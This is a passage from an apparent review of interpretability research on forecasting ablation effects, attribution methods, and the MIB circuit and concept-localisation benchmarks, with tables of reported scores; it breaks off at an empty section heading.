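Erramilli also used a simulated system to illustrate why held-out interventions are needed. An irrelevant component received the same pattern of pushes as a component that mattered, so the two were indistinguishable in the fitting data. They could be told apart only with a new set of interventions.

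### When a sum is enough

Multiplying a forecast by a constant cannot correct for an interaction between components that the forecast leaves out. Erramilli re-examined the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, which contains name movers, their backups, and two "negative name movers" that push down names other heads have already copied. Ablating the two negative heads with the name movers intact raised the logit difference by 2.27 on average, while ablating the name movers alone lowered it by about 0.30. Adding these effects predicts a rise of 1.97 for ablating both groups, but the actual rise was 0.14 because the negative heads had little left to push down without the name movers.

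The same interaction showed up in forecasts for 239 mixed sets of heads. A model that added up separate effects for the three groups had a held-out R² of 0.752. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised it to 0.887, while including the one between name movers and backups raised it only to 0.774. The second gain is surprisingly small, since the backups are the best-known case of heads compensating for one another. Removing all the name movers and all the backups lowered the logit difference by 1.87, compared with an additive forecast of 0.81. But few of the mixed sets came close to removing both groups completely, so the backup interaction contributed little to the average score, and it could have looked much more important in a different sample of ablations.

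Whether a sum is enough also depends on how researchers divide the network into components. Erramilli used Tracr, which compiles small programs into transformers, to build networks that detect the symbol A followed by B. If the components include the finished detector, a sum forecasts the output perfectly. If the components of the same network include only "the previous symbol is A" and "the current symbol is B", a sum explains about half of the variation, and adding the product of the two makes the forecast perfect again.

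The last test used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight chat model. Erramilli took eight directions that separate harmful requests from benign ones, one from each of eight layers, and added combinations of them to the model's hidden vectors. The measured output compared the model's probability of beginning with a refusal to its probability of beginning by complying. A calibrated sum reached an R² of 0.983 on 128 unseen combinations and 224 unseen prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise interactions did not detectably change the average error.

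That score is impressive, but the task was fairly easy. The interventions were additions along eight preselected directions rather than ablations, and the test strength of 0.75 lay between the two strengths used for fitting, 0.5 and 1. Erramilli says the result describes the model's response to these particular interventions and does not identify a mechanism behind refusal. He proposes a shared benchmark, ObserverBench, to measure how often such results hold elsewhere.

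### Forecasts in words

A forecast can also be written as a sentence. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned language models to state what a patch would do. They used pairs of factual prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and divided the target model's layers into four blocks. For each patch, they took the hidden vectors for one token of the second prompt, averaged them over a block, and inserted the average throughout that block while the model processed the first prompt. Some patches changed the model's answer, for instance from France to Italy, and the researchers balanced the data so that these made up half of the cases.

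A second model, the explainer, received the prompt, the location of the patch, and the inserted vector, which took the place of a word in its input. It had to predict whether the patch would change the answer and what the new answer would be. The target in the main experiment was Qwen3-8B. One explainer was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company.

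In a second task, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained the explainers to predict how the hint affected the target's answer. The table gives scores out of 100. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, here averaged over changes and non-changes.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching: whole forecast correct | Patching: change or no change (F1) | Patching: content correct | Hints: whole forecast correct |
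|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two rows as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. The word "own" is slightly imprecise because fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target.

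A less interesting explanation for some of the gap in patching is that a copy of Qwen already works with vectors in Qwen's format. In a related experiment on describing features, explainers did better when their internal activations resembled the target's, and Llama-3.1-70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when it started with a pre-trained translation between the two formats. Format can't explain the larger gap on hints, because that task involves no inserted vectors. But a copy of Qwen could partly solve that task by answering the question itself, with and without the hint, which would be closer to simulation than to insight into its own workings.

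These forecasts also depart from the original purpose of component modelling. Shah and colleagues wanted a function simple enough to read, whereas the explainer is an 8-billion-parameter network that gives a correct answer without the reasons for it. It may be useful for deciding which patches to run, but Li and colleagues recommend checking its statements against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

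### Attribution scores as forecasts

Many interpretability methods produce scores that people read as forecasts, even if they were originally meant as descriptions. Direct attribution, a common example, gives the exact amount that each component adds to the model's final score, but removing the largest contributor would not necessarily do the most damage.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether a block's direct contribution to the reward predicts the effect of patching it. The tests used two reward models, which rate responses and which developers use to train chatbots towards preferred answers. Nadaf ranked 64 attention and feedforward blocks by direct contribution and again by patching effect. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the feedforward block in the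 last layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.60 units of reward, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the feedforward block in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 units.

The first-layer result makes sense because direct attribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late blocks to redundancy, with other routes making up for the loss. That is hard to accept for the last block, because only a final normalisation step follows it and no later component could compensate. Part of the gap therefore remains unexplained. The correlations also come from a single pair of responses for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), which Nadaf acknowledges as a limitation.

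Elsewhere, attribution scores have forecast the effects of ablations well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports strong agreement between direct attribution and the effects of ablating attention heads on its own test sentences. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores components by how strongly they interact with later ones and compares these scores with the damage from ablating single components in five Pythia language models. Within a layer, the average rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.96 for feedforward components and between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention. However, the researchers chose five components per layer to cover the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than five chosen at random.

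Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a harder case. These networks are trained without labels to rewrite hidden vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to detect positive or negative sentiment from the SAE features of GPT-2 small. They scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction using three attribution methods: SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of other features, and two gradient-based methods. They then steered or ablated features in GPT-2 and measured how highly the model scored "wonderful" relative to "awful".

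On a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But across 116 features, their best correlation with the size of the measured steering effect was only 0.28, and none of them predicted its direction better than chance. Methods can therefore agree with one another and still forecast effects poorly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. After they added a positive or negative clause, the best attribution scores ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. After they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the figure was 52%, about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

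The study's attribution scores explain the probe, while its interventions measure GPT-2 itself. The researchers chose this deliberately because people usually want to know about the language model. A method could therefore describe the probe accurately and still fail the test if the probe and GPT-2 rely on different features. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

The measured effects also vary somewhat. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats them as estimates and examines how they change when researchers resample the data, paraphrase the prompts or choose a different contrast. If an effect changes noticeably between samples, even a perfect explanation will mispredict some of the measurements.

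### Forecasts that restate the measurement

A near-perfect score can also be uninformative. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set out to test an explanation of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to forecast the effect of replacing each component's output with its average, with a correlation above 0.99 between the forecast and measured effects.

McCann first made the forecasts with attribution patching, and they failed badly. In five networks trained from different random starting points, or seeds, the correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. He thinks the forecasts failed because the gradient of the loss is small and noisy in a fully trained network, which makes it a poor predictor of what a large change will do.

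He then switched to integrated gradients. This method moves a component's value in small steps from its average to its normal value and adds up the gradient along the way, rather than taking the gradient at one point. The correlations rose above 0.999. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, they were 0.98 for integrated gradients and 0.05 for attribution patching, though this comparison involved only six blocks.

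Adding up a function's rate of change along a path always gives its total change between the two ends. Here the ends are the component's average and its normal value, so the total is exactly the effect of the ablation. The forecast therefore equals the measurement, apart from small numerical errors. McCann calls the result a tautological pass and says it only confirms that the code works. The forecast also takes more computation than the ablation, because he used 32 points on the path for each component, while the ablation takes a single run.

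The same reasoning applies to Zhang and Wang's correction. Their forecast is mathematically guaranteed to approach the true effect as they divide a patch into more steps, so its accuracy would not be evidence that anyone understood the component. They offer the correction as an approximation that takes little compute, and it is fine for that purpose.

To address this problem, McCann proposes testing across seeds. He used the effects computed in one network to forecast those in four others, after reordering and rotating the others' components to match the first network's as closely as possible. Forecasts can fail this test, and these did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69 over ten components.

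Forecasting ablation effects in a second network from an explanation of the first tests a different claim. If the forecasts fail, the explanation may be wrong, or the two networks may distribute the computation differently across their components. Successful forecasts would also be weak evidence for the explanation, because McCann could have made them from a table of the first network's ablation effects alone. Forecasting the effects of held-out combinations of ablations within a single network answers the objection more directly, because even an exact table of single-ablation effects does not determine the combined effects.

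## Benchmarks for locating circuits

The forecasts in the last section came from different networks, tasks and kinds of ablation, so their scores can't show which method is best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find concepts inside hidden vectors. In the circuit track, each method ranks the parts of the same network. The evaluators keep the top-ranked parts, patch the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

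### Fixed tasks, fixed counterfactuals and private test data

Researchers who introduce a circuit method usually choose the task, the counterfactual inputs and the score themselves, so they can easily end up with a setting that suits their method. MIB fixes all three. It has four tasks:

- indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
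- multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part

Circuit researchers had already studied the name task and arithmetic at length. Mueller and colleagues added the other two tasks because hardly anyone had studied them, so results on them help show whether earlier progress carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

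The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by current standards. Not every model is tested on every task, because there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a skill the model lacks. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

The counterfactual inputs matter because they partly define the task. In one of MIB's sentences, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the model should predict that Nick offers a nail to John. The counterfactual replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", so patching from it removes the information about which name occurs twice. If the counterfactual instead replaced John with a random name, the task would become choosing John over a name that isn't in the sentence, which may need different components. For arithmetic, "27 and 64" becomes "42 and 29". For multiple-choice questions, the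 right answer moves to another position or the letters change. MIB pairs every input with its counterfactuals in advance, so no method can benefit from a lucky pairing. Comparisons also need to use the same kind of ablation for every method, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing it can reverse a ranking.

Researchers can develop their methods on public data. To appear on the leaderboard, they upload their circuits, which the benchmark's server tests on private data. The private sentences for the name task contain names and objects that are not in the public training or test data. The protection is weaker for the colour task, whose private test set has only 50 questions.

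### Scoring a method at ten circuit sizes

MIB defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a rival, and "empty" is the model with every component patched. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

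Almost any circuit becomes faithful if it is large enough, so Mueller and colleagues score a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. An edge is a connection from one component to a later one, and keeping a whole component counts as keeping all the edges that leave it. They summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

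Suppose faithfulness is 0, 1.4 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1. Its distances from 1 are then 1, 0.4 and 0. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95

CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45

If the half-size circuit had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1, CPR would fall to 0.75 and CMD would improve to 0.25. At a faithfulness of 2, CPR would rise to 1.25 and CMD would worsen to 0.75. A method scores better on CPR the more its components help with the task, whereas a good CMD score requires finding all the components that shape the model's behaviour, including those that hurt performance. MIB therefore builds different circuits for the two metrics, ranking edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for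 CMD.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are 10% or smaller, but the area is measured on a linear scale, where those sizes are close together at one end. Faithfulness at 50% of the edges has a weight of 0.4 in CPR, while faithfulness at 1% has a weight below 0.01. This weighting also explains why random circuits score about 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD. A random half of the edges is normally useless, so faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit includes more than half the network, then rises to 1. The triangle under that rise has an area of 0.25.

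### The methods and their results

Most of the methods in MIB give each edge a score for how much it matters.

- Exact edge patching patches one edge at a time and measures the effect. It needs a separate run for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues could afford it only on the smallest models.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of those effects from a gradient.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual and the original. One version blends the two inputs and lets the network compute everything else, and another blends the activations, layer by layer.
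- Node attribution patching scores the individual numbers in a component's output instead of edges. It also has a version with integrated gradients.
- Information flow routes keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. This involves no intervention.
- Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. The training objective is to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping few edges.

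*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. It also argued for judging circuits by their faithfulness rather than by their overlap with a circuit found by hand.

The table shows the three combinations of model and task that every method covered. "Names" is indirect object identification and "colours" is the multiple-choice task. All patches use counterfactual inputs.

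| Method | CMD: GPT-2, names | CMD: Qwen, names | CMD: Qwen, colours | CPR: GPT-2, names | CPR: Qwen, names | CPR: Qwen, colours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 2.01 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.82 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
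| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG with blended inputs the best method on average across all the models and tasks. Its CMD rounds to 0.00 for Llama on both the name task and arithmetic. There is more room for improvement on the harder science questions in the challenge set, where the best CMD for Llama is 0.18, from plain EAP. Node-level methods do poorly on both scores, probably because each node counts as so many edges that a small circuit can contain very few nodes.

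UGS has a CPR close to 1 on the name task because its training objective is to match the full model. Methods with a higher CPR there overshoot the full model's performance. On Qwen's name task, plain EAP's CPR is no better than random, but its CMD is fairly good. It may be finding the edges with large effects without reliably distinguishing which of them help.

### Why exact measurement can lose

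Exact edge patching has the best (lowest) CMD on the name task in GPT-2, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen, it scores 0.49, while EAP, which only estimates the effects that exact patching measures, scores 0.16.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its measurements noisier. It also measures each edge separately, while the benchmark patches many edges together. The toy network from earlier, with the output 1 + 3·max(a, b), shows how measuring separately can mislead even when the measurements contain no error. If we add a component c that does nothing, exact patching gives it a score of zero, the same as a and b. A researcher who wants a circuit of one component then has to pick at random. Keeping a gives a faithfulness of 1, but keeping c gives 0.

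*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The effect of patching a set of components together is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group in the set. Faithfulness depends on all of these terms, because testing a circuit means patching everything outside it at once.

The effects of ablating different heads can interact strongly in GPT-2 small. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. The sum predicts a drop of 6.19 for ablating all 144 heads, but the actual drop is 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit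 is ablated.

It is less clear why EAP-IG does better. It takes its gradients on blended inputs, which put the whole network partway to the counterfactual state, and this may reveal components whose effect is hidden when everything else is intact. But interactions between components are probably not the whole explanation, since UGS considers many edges at once and isn't the best method overall. Running exact patching on Qwen with more examples would show how much of the problem is noise.

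### A network with a known circuit

A faithful circuit can do the task, but it may not be the one the network normally uses. To check this, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr can compile one from a program, but most of a compiled network's weights are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 transformers trained to contain chosen circuits.

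Gupta and colleagues start from a small program and assign each of its steps to particular components of the network. They train the network to give right answers. They also swap the value of a program step between two inputs, make the same swap in the matching components, and train the network to give the program's new answer. Finally, they swap components that have no role in the program and train the network to keep its answer unchanged. They found that without this last requirement, a network could pass the other tests while computing part of its answer in components outside the circuit. They kept training until the networks passed every test on the validation data.

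MIB includes one network of this kind. It has six layers with four heads each, performs a simplified version of the name task, and took 70 hours to train. Because the circuit's true edges are known, Mueller and colleagues can score a method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, which is about 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---:|
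| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

This ranking differs a good deal from the one for natural models. EAP-IG with blended inputs, the best method there, only ties with information flow routes here. EAP with mean ablation comes second, although its CMD on GPT-2's name task is a weak 0.28. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, since even the random ranking is 0.06 away from 0.5. However, exact patching ranks a true edge below a false one 72% of the time. Noise alone should give a score close to 0.5, so this result suggests a systematic cause, which nobody has identified.

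A ranking based on one network is weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. EAP-IG and ACDC did well, but plain EAP did badly. ACDC is an older method that tests edges one by one and drops those whose removal changes little. MIB's baselines don't include it.

Such networks may also be unnatural. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository, no component's effect depended measurably on the state of the rest of the network. They did not measure this in the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained from such programs. If those transformers also lack interactions between components, they leave out what makes circuits hard to find in GPT-2.

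### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, reasoning that each has its own biases. Their best entry averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask whose training starts from EAP-IG's scores. Its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. They tested it only on the three combinations in the table above.

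Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to pick edges from them. They recomputed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data. The scores of some edges were positive in some samples and negative in others. This happened for 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on the name task and 6.5% for Qwen on the colour questions. Their changes included dropping edges with unstable scores and reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores before choosing the rest by the magnitude of their scores. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

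On the public test data, their chosen combinations improved CMD in four of six cases and CPR in four of six. Most of the gains were small, such as a drop in CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294. On the private data, their entry did worse than plain EAP for Llama on the colour questions, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

Integer programming found circuits with much higher total edge scores than greedy selection did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores are inaccurate and that better ones might let integer programming improve faithfulness. Better scores may help less than they hope, because summing scores assumes that the edges' effects add up, so even exact scores would leave out interactions between edges.

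The remaining team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. On the name task, its method had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen, a similar pattern to exact edge patching.

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable but see no clear winner, because the best method depends on which score is used. Small gains also call for some caution because the baseline's reported score varies between papers. For EAP-IG with blended inputs, on GPT-2's name task with the private data, the CPR is 2.07 in the original benchmark paper, 1.85 in the contest report and 1.89 in the paper by Mondorf and colleagues. Mondorf and colleagues' own result of 2.43 is clearly above all three.

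### Methods from 2026

Researchers have kept using MIB since the contest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a gradient method with modified backpropagation rules, on Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made a much bigger improvement in September 2026, reaching first place on the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method, MAttr, learns a score for each component. At every training step, it picks a circuit size at random, mostly keeps the components with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference. Because the size keeps changing, MAttr learns a single ranking that should work at every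 size.

A CPR of 5.6 counts as a success, but it means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuit prefers the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model it is supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues themselves point out that overshooting at some sizes can make up for failures at others, and that large circuits dominate the score. They propose an alternative called compactness, which counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr has the highest CPR for every type of component they tried, and on compactness it is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind.

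The following month, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which targets interactions between components directly. It draws sets of components, patches each set together, and raises the scores of components in sets that cause damage when patched. The sets start large, so that a component and its backup can be patched at once, and shrink during training. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr's published circuits.

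Those totals correspond to an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MIB's random circuits get about 0.7, so by this measure MAttr, the leaderboard's top method, produces circuits that behave less like the model than random ones do. The comparison is a little unfair to MAttr, which trains for a large logit difference and so for the overshoot that CMD penalises. MAttr's circuits in this comparison are also made of whole components, whereas the random circuits and its leaderboard entry consist of edges. JuntaLearner's 0.24 isn't outstanding, since EAP-IG with blended inputs averages about 0.07 in MIB with edges.

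JuntaLearner's advantage over exact patching is also modest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a separate test on attention heads, with three models and five tasks. They averaged faithfulness over circuit sizes in a way that favours small circuits and gives no credit for overshooting. JuntaLearner with one configuration per model and exact patching of single heads both scored 0.59. JuntaLearner's clearer benefit was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97 minutes.

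### What a circuit predicts

A circuit implies the prediction that patching everything outside it will leave the output unchanged, giving a faithfulness of 1. CMD measures how far the actual faithfulness is from that value. CPR increases when the output changes in a favourable direction, so it does not measure prediction accuracy. A leaderboard sorted by CPR can be useful for comparing how well methods find components that help with a task, but it should not be read as a ranking of explanations.

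A circuit with a perfect CMD can still be wrong on individual inputs, because faithfulness, like the loss in causal scrubbing, is an average over inputs, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The circuit is also only a list of parts, without a description of what each one computes, so it can't be used to predict what the model would output if one part took its value from another sentence. Gupta and colleagues call faithfulness a weaker form of causal consistency, which requires the explanation to predict how the output changes under interventions on the network's activations.

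Knowing a faithful circuit is also not enough to predict what happens when the circuit itself is removed. In the toy network, a alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but ablating it has no effect because b takes over. JuntaLearner's evaluation adds two scores for this. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched, and "net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. MAttr beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, but lost on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to training, because each method does best on the kind of intervention used to train it. During training, MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit, as a kill test does.

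MIB's private test set offers weaker protection here because it uses new sentences and questions but the same intervention that MAttr and UGS trained on, which is to keep a chosen part of the network and replace the rest. By the standard of component modelling, only the inputs are held out. MIB could also patch random sets of edges and check whether a method's scores predict the damage. Methods that estimate effects, such as EAP, already produce the estimates this test needs. MAttr produces only a ranking, so someone would first have to fit a scale that converts it into predicted changes in the logit difference.

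## Benchmarks for locating concepts, and whether trained methods inflate their scores

MIB's second track tests claims about what parts of a network represent, whereas a circuit only lists the parts. A researcher picks a concept, such as whether an addition needs a carried one, and identifies the features of a hidden vector that hold it. The evaluators copy the values of those features from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then check whether the answer changes as the concept implies. The methods with the best scores learn their features by training on this kind of swap, and researchers disagree about whether such scores show how the network works or only what a trained intervention can make it do.

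### Swapping one variable of a small program

The test begins with a causal model, a small program whose variables stand for concepts. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use a program that follows the method children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum reaches 10 and to 0 otherwise, then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.

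The counterfactual input in their example is 30 + 47, where the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. Suppose the program runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47. The ones digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the program outputs 32. The evaluators then run the network on 17 + 25, replacing the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 counts as a match. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 77 would suggest that it had copied the whole problem.

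Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that end in a match:

IIA = swaps after which network and program give the same answer / all swaps

The program often predicts an answer that is right for neither input. MIB excludes pairs where the network gets either original problem wrong, so a mismatch can't simply be because the network failed at arithmetic.

A feature can be one of the numbers in the hidden vector, or any coordinate that a researcher gets by transforming the vector reversibly, for example by rotating it. The researcher transforms both vectors, swaps the chosen coordinates and transforms the result back. Methods differ in how they obtain the coordinates.

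Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them from the swaps. With a single direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h is the hidden vector on the original input and h′ the one on the counterfactual input. Only the amount along v changes. DAS starts from a random v, leaves the network's weights alone, and adjusts v by gradient descent until the patched network tends to give the answer that the program predicts. Concepts that need more room get several perpendicular directions.

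### CausalGym and RAVEL

Two benchmarks from 2024 prepared the ground. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 tasks, nearly all from an existing collection of grammar tests. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the counterfactual "The authors near the senators" with "are". They scored a patch by how far it moved the odds between the two words:

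score = log [ p(is) / p(are) before the patch × p(are) / p(is) after it ]

A score of zero means no effect. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe scored 3.42, and the difference between the average singular and average plural vectors scored 2.91. A random direction scored 0.01.

DAS had an unfair advantage, though, because it can also make a model produce arbitrary answers. Arora and colleagues therefore added control tasks with arbitrary labels and calculated each method's selectivity by subtracting its score on these tasks from its score on the original ones. The probe had the highest selectivity in every model with at least 160 million parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe scored 3.79, the difference of averages 2.85 and DAS 2.48.

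RAVEL, the other benchmark, also requires a patch to leave unrelated facts alone. For example, if a researcher copies Tokyo's country features into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. MIB includes the part of RAVEL that covers a city's country, continent and language. Half of the prompts in that part ask about the fact that the patch should change, and half ask about another fact. Copying the whole hidden vector changes all of these facts, so it gets only about half of the cases right.

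### MIB's results

MIB compares DAS with four other approaches. Three of them start from ready-made coordinates and train a mask to select which coordinates to swap. These coordinates are the plain dimensions of the hidden vector, its principal components (the directions along which it varies most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The fourth approach swaps the whole vector.

For multiple-choice questions, the causal model has two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the right answer is D in the original question, while in the counterfactual question the options are labeled Q, R, S and T and the second is right. Replacing the original position with the counterfactual one should make the network answer B, the label of the original question's second option, while replacing the letter should make it answer R.

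The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. "Colours" refers to MIB's simple colour questions and "science" to its easy science questions.

| What the patch swaps | Colours: position | Colours: letter | Science: position | Carry | City's continent | City's language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAS directions | 78 (93) | 90 (99) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) | 69 (77) | 60 (66) |
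| Plain dimensions | 57 (66) | 85 (98) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) | 64 (69) | 57 (59) |
| Principal components | 65 (76) | 49 (60) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) | 65 (78) | 49 (53) |
| SAE features | 56 (66) | 74 (99) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) | 64 (73) | 48 (53) |
| Whole vector | 49 (69) | 74 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) | 52 (61) | 48 (58) |

DAS has the best average in every column, though it only ties with plain dimensions on the carry. SAE features are no better than plain dimensions in Llama, which is disappointing for a technique meant to find the units in which a network represents concepts. Results were similar in Gemma-2, where SAE features beat plain dimensions by one point on a city's continent and did worse on every other variable.

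No method does well on the carry. In Gemma-2, the average scores range from 30% to 33%, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level, and DAS does slightly worse than the masks. They suggest that the networks may not use a carry, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can isolate. A low IIA isn't enough to determine whether one of these explanations is right or the method simply failed, because the score tests the program and the features together.

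For indirect object identification, MIB instead measures how closely the causal model predicts the logit difference after a patch. The score is the mean squared error, so overshooting makes it worse. For the position of the repeated name, DAS has an error of 1.93, compared with 2.00 for principal components, 2.05 for plain dimensions and 2.26 for swapping whole attention heads. DAS leads by much less here than on most of the accuracy tests, and even with DAS the prediction is typically off by about 1.4 logits.

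### Featurizers that are too flexible

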